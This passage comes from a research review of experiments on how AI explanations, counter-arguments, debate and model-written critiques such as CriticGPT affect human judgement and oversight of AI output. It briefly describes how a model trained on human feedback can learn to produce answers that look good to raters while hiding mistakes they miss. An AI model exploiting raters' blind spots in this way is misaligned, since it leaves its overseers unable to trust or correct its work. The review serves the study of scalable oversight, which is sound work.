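The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Specific doubts therefore clearly helped people choose what to check, but may or may not have helped them judge whether it was correct. The benefit can't all be attributed to the reasons, because the system also ranked the doubts and pointed to smaller pieces of text. A fairer test of the reasons would give both groups the same ranked list and explain the doubts to only one of them.

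Participants' comments suggest that the reasons had some effect. One complained that a low-confidence label didn't make clear exactly what the system was unsure about. Others said the explanations helped them work out what to search for or see that a sentence contained several claims to check separately. But about half also found the explanations too long or repetitive.

This help carried a risk, because people paid less attention to sentences without marked doubts. One participant saw no chance of checking a factual error in such a sentence. Specific doubts, unlike general hedges, can make the rest of a text seem safer than it is. Trusting the unmarked sentences more is justified only if the AI finds most of its errors.

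Readers therefore seem to use a confidence level to decide whether to check something, and a reason to decide where to look and what to look for. If they can't check anything, a reason may add little, as when extra text failed to help people judge exam answers. In the fact-checking study, certainty levels also seemed to matter less to people who had reasons. The share of verdicts people used was 21 points higher at high certainty than at low certainty without explanations, and 12 points higher with uncertainty explanations. The difference between these gaps was well within what chance could produce, so it is at most weak evidence.

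### Assumptions behind a plan

An AI can also go wrong by assuming something false about the task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether examining the AI's assumptions helps people find such mistakes. The 214 participants reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. GPT-4o had written a plan for each task and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

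One group had to choose a step in each plan and identify what the AI had assumed there. They could select from assumptions written by GPT-4o, including a false one, or write their own. This required more thought than reading a list of caveats, but less than coming up with every objection. A second group identified the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

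Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the errors and accepted the sound drafts. The group that examined assumptions had the highest accuracy and the lowest rates of overreliance and underreliance. It did significantly better than the "what if" group on accuracy and overreliance, but not significantly better than the group with no exercise. The "what if" group had the highest overreliance, so the difference between the two exercise groups may be partly because the "what if" exercise made people do worse.

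A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues reported that examining assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with no exercise. The same analysis gives higher accuracy on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, which is the opposite of the unadjusted results. The analysis may have accidentally swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case it would be evidence for examining assumptions. But this is a guess, and until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment isn't good evidence that examining assumptions is better than no exercise.

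People's ratings did not match their performance here either. Those who did both exercises gave them higher helpfulness ratings than people who did only one, but were not significantly more accurate.

Stated assumptions could still help. Every plan depends on assumptions, so their presence doesn't indicate that the plan is wrong, but the reader often knows things about the task that the AI doesn't, such as who will read the text or which documents are available. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant who had been unsure how to start checking a draft considered the assumptions behind one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the task materials. Writing "I'm not sure" at the top of the draft would not have pointed to that problem.

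## Experiments in which the AI argues against its answer or presents both sides

Besides naming its doubts, an AI can argue for a different answer, which may prompt readers to consider the opposite. But a language model can argue against right answers as well as wrong ones, so researchers have tried several ways to make the opposing case useful. Some researchers show it only to people who trust the AI highly, some get it from a second model, and some present both sides without a verdict.

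### Counter-explanations for people with high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every question, and the ratings predicted how they treated its next piece of advice. Doctors who had first disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

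The next experiments tried to offset these biases. One group saw GPT-4o's counter-explanations only after a trust rating of 9 or 10, a second saw them with every answer, and a third never saw them. Each group had 30 laypeople for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses.

When trust was high, the selective counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%, compared with no explanation. These figures cover only questions on which the person had initially disagreed with the AI. Across all trust levels, the improvements were smaller.

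Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rates of overreliance and underreliance together, and this total fell by 19% to 36%. It fell by at least 19% even in the setting where overreliance fell by only 10%, so people there must have rejected fewer right answers too, rather than just becoming more sceptical. Perhaps a weak objection reassures people who doubt a right answer. For example, when the AI answered that water dissolves salts well because of its strong polarity, its only objection was that low pH might help with certain salts. Someone who had first chosen low pH could see that the case for it was weak.

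Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared with every answer. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read them less carefully when they always appear, which resembles the "cry wolf" effect of frequent false alarms.

Justifying explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19% when they appeared only at low trust (a rating of 4 or lower). Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw these explanations with every diagnosis. In both tasks, the best results came from showing justifications at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust. So the better kind of explanation may depend on whether the reader is about to rely on the AI too little or too much.

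Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time to think. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced inappropriate reliance and raised accuracy, though it gave them no new information. People who saw justifications had to wait 15 seconds, and the counter-explanations probably came with the same delay. A comparison group with the same pause and no explanation would have shown how much the counter-explanations themselves added.

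A final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, instead of a simulated assistant. The model attempted each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. Its counter-explanation was the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so an objection appeared only when the attempts disagreed, whereas GPT-4o had written objections on request. When trust was high, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, people saw justifications, and underreliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

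These experiments were small. In an analysis that averaged results by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough high-trust or low-trust questions to be included. Explanations can also change later trust ratings, so the high-trust questions in one group may involve different kinds of people from those in another.

The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating this from earlier interactions, for example from the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust, so an assistant would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

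A trust rating of 9 was too high for the simulated assistants because they were wrong so often, but the same rating could be reasonable for a much more accurate AI.

### An objection from a second model

GPT-4o's counter-explanations still endorsed the recommended answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) instead tested objections from a second model that had reached a different verdict. In the experiment, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the main model's verdict. One group saw only that. A second group also saw highlighted words that supported the verdict. A third saw those words plus another model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it. The fourth saw words for and against the verdict, all highlighted by the main model.

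The second model's dissent significantly reduced overreliance compared with the justification, and also reduced it more than a single model's two-sided highlights did. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

A later group of 45 people judged the same reviews without any AI and scored 61%. The people who saw a dissent agreed with the main model about as often as this unaided group did, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. Many who saw the dissent also commented that they distrusted the AI's suggestions. The dissent seems to have led people to ignore the AI and use their own judgement. Doing so did not lower their accuracy here because the main model was right on only 12 of these 20 reviews, compared with about 87% of reviews in general.

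Every review in the experiment came with a dissent, so its presence couldn't help people tell which verdicts were wrong, as it could in ordinary use. The main model misjudged 38 of 320 test reviews, and the two models disagreed on 32. The main model was wrong in at least 8 of these disagreements, so a dissent was at least 2.5 times as likely when it was wrong as when it was right. But the second model was less accurate (79%), so the main model must have been right in most of the disagreements. A dissent was therefore a good reason to check the verdict, but a reader with no other information should still have followed the main model.

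Reingold and colleagues also describe how to produce a dissent for almost any review. They add the review, with the opposite label, to a small training set and train a new model on it. With 320 training examples, the new model gave the opposite verdict 91% of the time and was still right on 84% of test reviews. But if nearly every verdict came with a dissent, the dissents wouldn't help a reader tell which verdicts were wrong, just as a devil's advocate who opposes every plan doesn't help identify the bad ones.

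In the experiment, people were less willing to depart from the verdict when both sides came from the same model than when a second model disagreed. This might mean that self-criticism works less well than outside criticism, but the second model supplied a contrary verdict as well as contrary evidence, and either could explain the difference. The outside dissent also reduced overreliance without improving accuracy, so its stronger effect isn't evidence of better judgement. A fairer test would show everyone the same objection and vary only which model people think it came from.

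The result does give some reason to expect that people will keep following an AI that lists reasons against its answer and then repeats the answer. A second model isn't a fully independent critic either. Both models in this experiment had learned from the same reviews, so they could make the same mistakes, and no disagreement would appear when they did.

### Arguing both sides of a claim

A two-sided explanation can also leave out the verdict, so the reader has to decide which case is stronger. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. The AI was GPT-3.5, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. Each of 80 participants checked 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. The last column combines the first two, weighted by the AI's accuracy.

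| What participants saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 74% |
| AI's verdict and justification | 87% | 35% | 76% |
| A case for each side, no verdict | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Passages, verdict and justification | 87% | 43% | 77% |

Compared with justifications, the two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. Both changes were statistically significant, although each group had only 16 people. If the effects stayed the same size, two-sided explanations would make people more accurate overall only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

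They were also no better than the Wikipedia passages, whether the AI was right or wrong. The passages took about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a justification.

The participants' comments help explain when two-sided explanations work. About 42% of the reasons they gave compared how convincing the two cases were, and another 27% mentioned that both cases pointed to the same answer. The cases agreed because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue its assigned side and replied that a claim was true when asked why it was false. In another case, it argued that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that the planet has more than 13.

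Such failures help the reader because they are more likely when GPT-3.5 argues for the wrong side. But GPT-3.5 could also invent a fact and argue smoothly from it. For example, given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, it repeated that ranking in its argument for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against it. A reader who saw only these two paragraphs could not tell which number was right.

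Better models could make two-sided explanations more or less useful. A model that argues well for either side would give readers fewer clues about which side is right. But if the model didn't invent facts, its case for the wrong side would be visibly weaker, which would help readers identify the right answer. Debate between models, in which each side can attack the other's claims, is one attempt to expose invented facts.

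### Leaving out the recommendation

Miller proposes giving evidence for and against each possible answer, usually without a recommendation, when the stakes are at least moderate and people have time to explore. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer and look for reasons to accept it. Experts tend instead to use intuition to find a few likely options and then test each one.

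Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). The doctor chooses which diagnoses to examine and makes the decision. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too, and that using it is likely to take more effort than following a recommendation.

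Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI calculated how strongly each of six features, such as the house's age, supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | other bands)]

A feature's weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A feature that is twice as common among cheap houses as among the rest has a weight of log 2 for "low", and one that is half as common has a weight of −log 2, which counts against "low".

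One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence, but not which price band it referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three bands, with no recommendation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave that their answer was right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three bands |
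|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for nearly all of the fall in agreement with wrong answers, because such agreement was just as low in the second group as in the third. Evidence on all three bands helped people find right answers they would otherwise have missed. The experiment did not test a recommendation together with evidence on every option, a design close to the one that helped students so much on the law-test questions.

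The third group's Brier score was significantly better than the other two groups' scores, and its members took no longer. But someone who gave every answer a 50% likelihood would have scored 0.25, which is better than any group's average. The task was unusually hard because Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

This choice also favoured leaving out the recommendation. The third group agreed with the AI's wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often than the first group did, and with its right answers 6.6 points less often, a ratio of about 3.1 to 1. Under the break-even condition, the change would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. If they found it half the time, the limit would be about 61%.

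In a second experiment, 95 people also explained their choices. Those shown evidence on all three bands referred to the evidence more often than the others, and they noticed when two bands had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and everyone chose it, when the right answer was "high". A two-sided display can reveal when a model gives options similar support, but it does little to stop people accepting a confident wrong answer, since the evidence on both sides comes from the same model.

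### Why a second test found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result with 375 people in Germany. The participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and received a larger bonus for more accurate estimates. The AI alone had a Brier score of 0.178.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
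|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group received the version closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average score. The differences in Brier score between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the design did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people without help.

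The two experiments differed in many ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three price bands | Above or below the median |
| Features per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| AI's accuracy on the cases | 50% | 75% |
| Format of the evidence | Charts | Charts and text |
| Access to the evidence | Some visible from the start | Hidden behind buttons |

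The AI's accuracy may be the most important difference. Even Le and colleagues' favourable figures imply almost no gain in accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time. The number of options probably matters too. When there are only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so showing both sides can't direct people to an alternative that an ordinary explanation would have left out.

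Having to request the evidence may also have contributed to the poor result. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to request it opened both sides every time. The group that saw the same evidence automatically scored better on average, though this could be chance. Kornowicz added text because people in a pretest had found bar charts hard to understand, so the charts alone are unlikely to explain the poor result.

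Participants who could request evidence from the AI but got no recommendation still reasoned differently from those without an AI. When describing how they had reached their estimates, they mentioned 1.6 personal characteristics on average, no more than the other groups with AI help, while unaided participants mentioned 3.1. People may therefore hand over part of their thinking to an AI even when it gives no answer.

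Neither experiment tested the situation Miller had in mind, in which an expert makes an important decision among several options. An expert can bring knowledge that the model lacks and may recognise that a piece of evidence is irrelevant. Laypeople estimating incomes from a list of personal details have much less to add.

### Explaining the difference from the reader's likely answer

An AI can also address the alternative the reader probably has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI acknowledged that many people would choose resistance training and that it might build more muscle, but recommended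 pilates for its flexibility benefits.

The system predicted the likely human answer with a model trained on laypeople's earlier choices. It compared this answer with the AI's recommendation in terms of intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into text. Other groups saw a comparison with a random exercise or with their own first choice, read an ordinary justification, or got no AI help. Everyone answered five questions without help before and after the main task. The last column gives the later scores, adjusted for the earlier ones.

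| Help during the main task | Accuracy during the task | Overreliance | Later score without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | n/a | 32% |
| Ordinary justification | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from a comparison with the predicted answer than from an ordinary justification. The comparison made no clear difference to their accuracy or overreliance while they were using the AI. The AI was right 71% of the time, so every group would have done better by always following it.

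These comparisons had little chance to reduce overreliance in the experiment. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose, and the alternative was also wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this as one reason overreliance did not fall, and propose testing cases in which the alternative is better than the recommendation.

Making people choose first did not reduce overreliance either, although it had in earlier studies. An explanation of why someone's own choice is inferior may be especially persuasive, which would cancel the benefit of making them think. These comparisons mention an alternative, but they are still justifying explanations because they argue that the AI's answer is better.

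What people learned about exercise could still help them question bad recommendations later. Buçinca and colleagues tested people's knowledge immediately after the task, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasts or helps people judge an AI's advice. The improvement was also uneven. After comparisons with the predicted answer, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking answered 52% of the test questions correctly, while those who scored low answered 42%.

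## Experiments in which critiques help people judge AI output

Most people in the previous experiments used an AI as an adviser to help them answer a question. Overseers instead judge the AI's work, and developers often use their judgements to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they preferred. If raters keep missing a type of mistake, the model can learn to write answers that look good to them but contain that mistake.

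This becomes harder to prevent as models take on work that raters could not do themselves. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that help people judge such work. One of the simplest is to have a model point out flaws for a person to check, in the hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

A critique gives the reader more to check than a caveat does. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe a request for a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. The critic model wrote that this check would let through folders with similar names, which anyone who knows a little programming can confirm by trying "/safedir-old". A caveat that the code could have security problems would have applied to most code.

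### More flaws found in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports an early test, run by OpenAI researchers in 2022, of whether critiques help people judge AI output. Raters read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. In a typical example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game. A rater could check this quickly because the story ended with the words "Minecraft Steve".

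With critiques, raters found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without. Their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

These figures alone don't show that raters judged the summaries more accurately, because there was no answer key. The model also had to write critiques even when it could find nothing wrong, and someone who reads eight complaints about a good summary may well lower its score.

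The researchers partly dealt with this problem by having people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each flaw that raters reported was valid, and accepted 71% of those from raters with critiques and 73% from raters without.

Critiques led raters to make more objections of about the same quality. The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Combined with the acceptance rates, these figures imply that invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. When a summary has a serious hidden flaw, the extra valid objections are worth the extra invalid ones. But every objection to a flawless summary would be invalid, and experiments with planted flaws can't show how many of those objections raters would believe.

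### What a model can detect and what it can explain

A model may also have information about a flaw that it doesn't put into words. The OpenAI researchers trained the same model to write answers, estimate whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. They then compared how well it detected flaws with how well it explained them.

The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers picked the better one in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe flaw. The difference between the two methods is

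gap = quality of answers picked by the model's estimate − quality of answers picked by its critiques

A positive gap suggests that the model can detect problems that its critiques don't convey. The gap was positive for summaries and did not shrink in larger models. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension.

A positive gap can exist even if the model left out no reason it could have given. The researchers suggest that the model might detect the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor. That style can help predict a summary's quality without pointing to anything a reader could check. A confidence figure may therefore carry information that no critique can, which is a reason to use it when deciding which answers to check more closely.

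Critiques can also uncover problems missed by a model that only estimates whether a problem exists. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critic models caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that reviewers could be tested on known bugs. Other programmers reviewed the code without AI help. They typically had five years of experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's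 reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also made trivial complaints and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than the human reviewers did. Length partly explains this, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. If each comment had an independent 10% chance of being invented, 19% of two-comment reviews and 41% of five-comment reviews would contain an invented bug.

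McAleese and colleagues made this tradeoff adjustable. Their software generates 28 candidate reviews and keeps the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + (length bonus × number of comments)

The predicted quality comes from a model trained on raters' preferences. Raising the length bonus produces reviews that report more real bugs and more made-up ones. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training. Under the break-even condition, the best setting should depend on how often the code is wrong and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

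People can filter out some of the false claims. In another part of the study, programmers started from CriticGPT's review and could add, edit or delete comments, and often deleted some. Their final reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They still contained more of these than reviews by people working alone.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT may have picked out the worse answers, or its critiques may have persuaded raters to mark answers down, and the comparison can't separate the two.

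### Whether finding more flaws means judging better

The code in the main experiments always contained a known bug, so nobody could wrongly reject a working program. The results therefore don't show whether CriticGPT would help people decide which programs to accept.

In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help programmers judge which code is correct. Programmers saw two solutions to a hard contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy.

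The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find these bugs. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each solution. It was also an early version without the search over candidate reviews. A stronger critic might have helped, but this was the study's only direct test of whether people chose correctly, and it did not show the large benefit seen in the bug counts.

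Finding more flaws helps a reader decide whether to accept or reject work only if the additional flaws are mostly real, serious enough to matter and more common in bad work than in good work. When two solutions each come with a list of complaints, the reader has to work out which complaints are valid, which can be nearly as hard as reviewing the code.

### Judging a critique of a critique

If checking a critique is too hard, a second critic could review the first. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) proposes that each further level of criticism is easier to judge than the one below it, much as a manager can review a report without redoing the work. In this paper, a critic compares two solutions to a multiple-choice question, discusses their reasoning and gives its own answer, rather than listing flaws. At the next level, a critic compares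 two of these critiques and answers the question again.

The first experiment tested the idea without AI, using 32 people with university degrees. On school mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when they answered directly, 83% after comparing two solutions (a first-level critique) and 91% after also comparing two of those critiques (a second-level critique). Some of this improvement comes from combining several people's work. A majority vote among direct answers, with about as much total effort as the second-level critiques, was right 82% of the time. A vote among first-level critiques was right 87% of the time, so the second level added about 4 points.

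The same people then judged solutions and critiques written by two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, on questions where the models did better than the people did alone.

| People's accuracy | Alone | With two AI solutions | With critiques too | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
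| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's solutions. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the four rows, and adding critiques of critiques raised it in only one. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each is based on 64 judgements. If so, each added level of criticism changed the number of correct judgements by between one and five.

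People usually scored higher than the AI output they had just read. For example, the larger model's mathematics solutions were right 63.3% of the time, and people who compared two of them were right 68.8%. But Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's two solutions often conflicted, which gave readers an unusually good chance to improve on the model's accuracy.

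The experiment also doesn't test the most ambitious version of the idea, in which people have to rely on critiques because they can't understand the solutions. Readers at every level could still see the question and the original solutions, but an overseer of far more capable AI might not understand its solutions at all.

### Evidence without a verdict

A reviewer model can also help by collecting evidence and leaving the judgement to the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared ten conditions to find out which parts of a reviewer's output are useful. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI reviewer, also a version of Gemini, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this many times, and its confidence was the share of attempts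 that reached the most common verdict.

Across 1,918 sentences, the AI reviewer was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the reviewer's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Using people's votes for these sentences and the reviewer's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

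The main experiment tested whether the reviewer could help people even with sentences that were difficult for it. Each condition had a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no AI help, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete reviews, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone could also do their own research online.

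| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the first two columns.

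Search results with quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. The researchers hid the AI's conclusion from these raters so that they could use what it had found without deferring to it. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Overall, raters who saw these additions did not do significantly better than those without help. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they added explanations to sources.

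The advantage of hiding the verdict depends on how often the AI reviewer is wrong. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate reviewer, seeing its reasoning and verdicts would help them more than seeing quotations alone once it was right more than about 74% of the time. Quotations did best here because people were judging only the hard sentences. On the easier ones, a verdict would probably have helped people more, but accepting the AI's verdict without human involvement would have been even better.

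The two opposing reviews didn't help people when the AI was right or harm them when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the reviews. This condition had twice as much text as the next longest, and the model had not been trained to argue for both sides. Search results without selected quotations also made little difference, with an accuracy of 68.7%.

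Warnings did not prevent overreliance. Raters saw reminders in several places on the screen that the AI's output could be misleading, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still followed many wrong verdicts. In a follow-up, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time. This did not reduce overreliance either, although higher pay had done so in the maze experiments.

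The evidence for showing quotations alone is weaker than it looks in the table. Quotations alone were the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly beat no help (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would differ from no help by this much in either direction. Quotations alone also did not significantly beat most of the other kinds of help.

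The reviewer wrote a critique when it judged the sentence inaccurate and a justification when it judged the sentence accurate. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the reviewer's judgment was right, but not by whether it wrote a critique or a justification. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a mistaken critique misleads people as much as a mistaken justification.

### The same help for practised raters

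Jain and colleagues then collected more judgements from people shown search results and quotations. This round had 264 participants, some of whom had taken part before. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences. When the researchers combined these people's votes on the difficult sentences with the AI's verdicts on the easier ones, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using votes from people without help.

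A later round suggests that much of this gain came from practice. By then the pool of raters had more experience, and those without AI help judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing raters search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% with votes from people who saw quotations.

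The selected evidence may have helped beginners by doing work that experienced raters could do themselves. But the AI's verdicts could still mislead experienced raters. Professional overseers are experienced too, so a method that helps first-time participants may not help them, or may make their judgements worse. Developers would need to retest the method as their raters improve.

### Opposing arguments for people who know little

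Opposing arguments did better in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each made three arguments of at most 100 words and could respond to the other's earlier ones. People chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. A comparison group saw a single model argue for one statement, which could be true or false.

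| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The first row shows the main result, a statistically significant increase. But the group in that row started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve than the group with one-sided arguments. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance.

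Neither of the two other groups that read debates improved significantly on its own, but accuracy for all three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, which makes a real benefit more likely. The later discussions added little or nothing.

People's confidence after a debate was also a useful sign of whether they were right. Of those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same analysis. An overseer could use this confidence to decide which judgements to accept and which to send to someone else.

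Jain and colleagues' raters may have gained nothing from opposing arguments because they were right about two-thirds of the time without AI help, while Carro and colleagues' participants started near chance. Carro and colleagues' debates were also shorter, and the debaters responded to each other. Jain and colleagues showed the two reviews together, so neither exposed the other's mistakes.

The one-sided argument is a poor proxy for an ordinary justification because the researchers had the model argue for false statements as often as true ones. Someone who believed it every time would score about 50%. A real assistant usually argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. If it were right 70% of the time, people who always followed it would score higher than any of the debate groups.

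### Showing the AI's two best answers

Showing an AI's two most likely answers is a shorter way to present alternatives. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. People saw both answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own.

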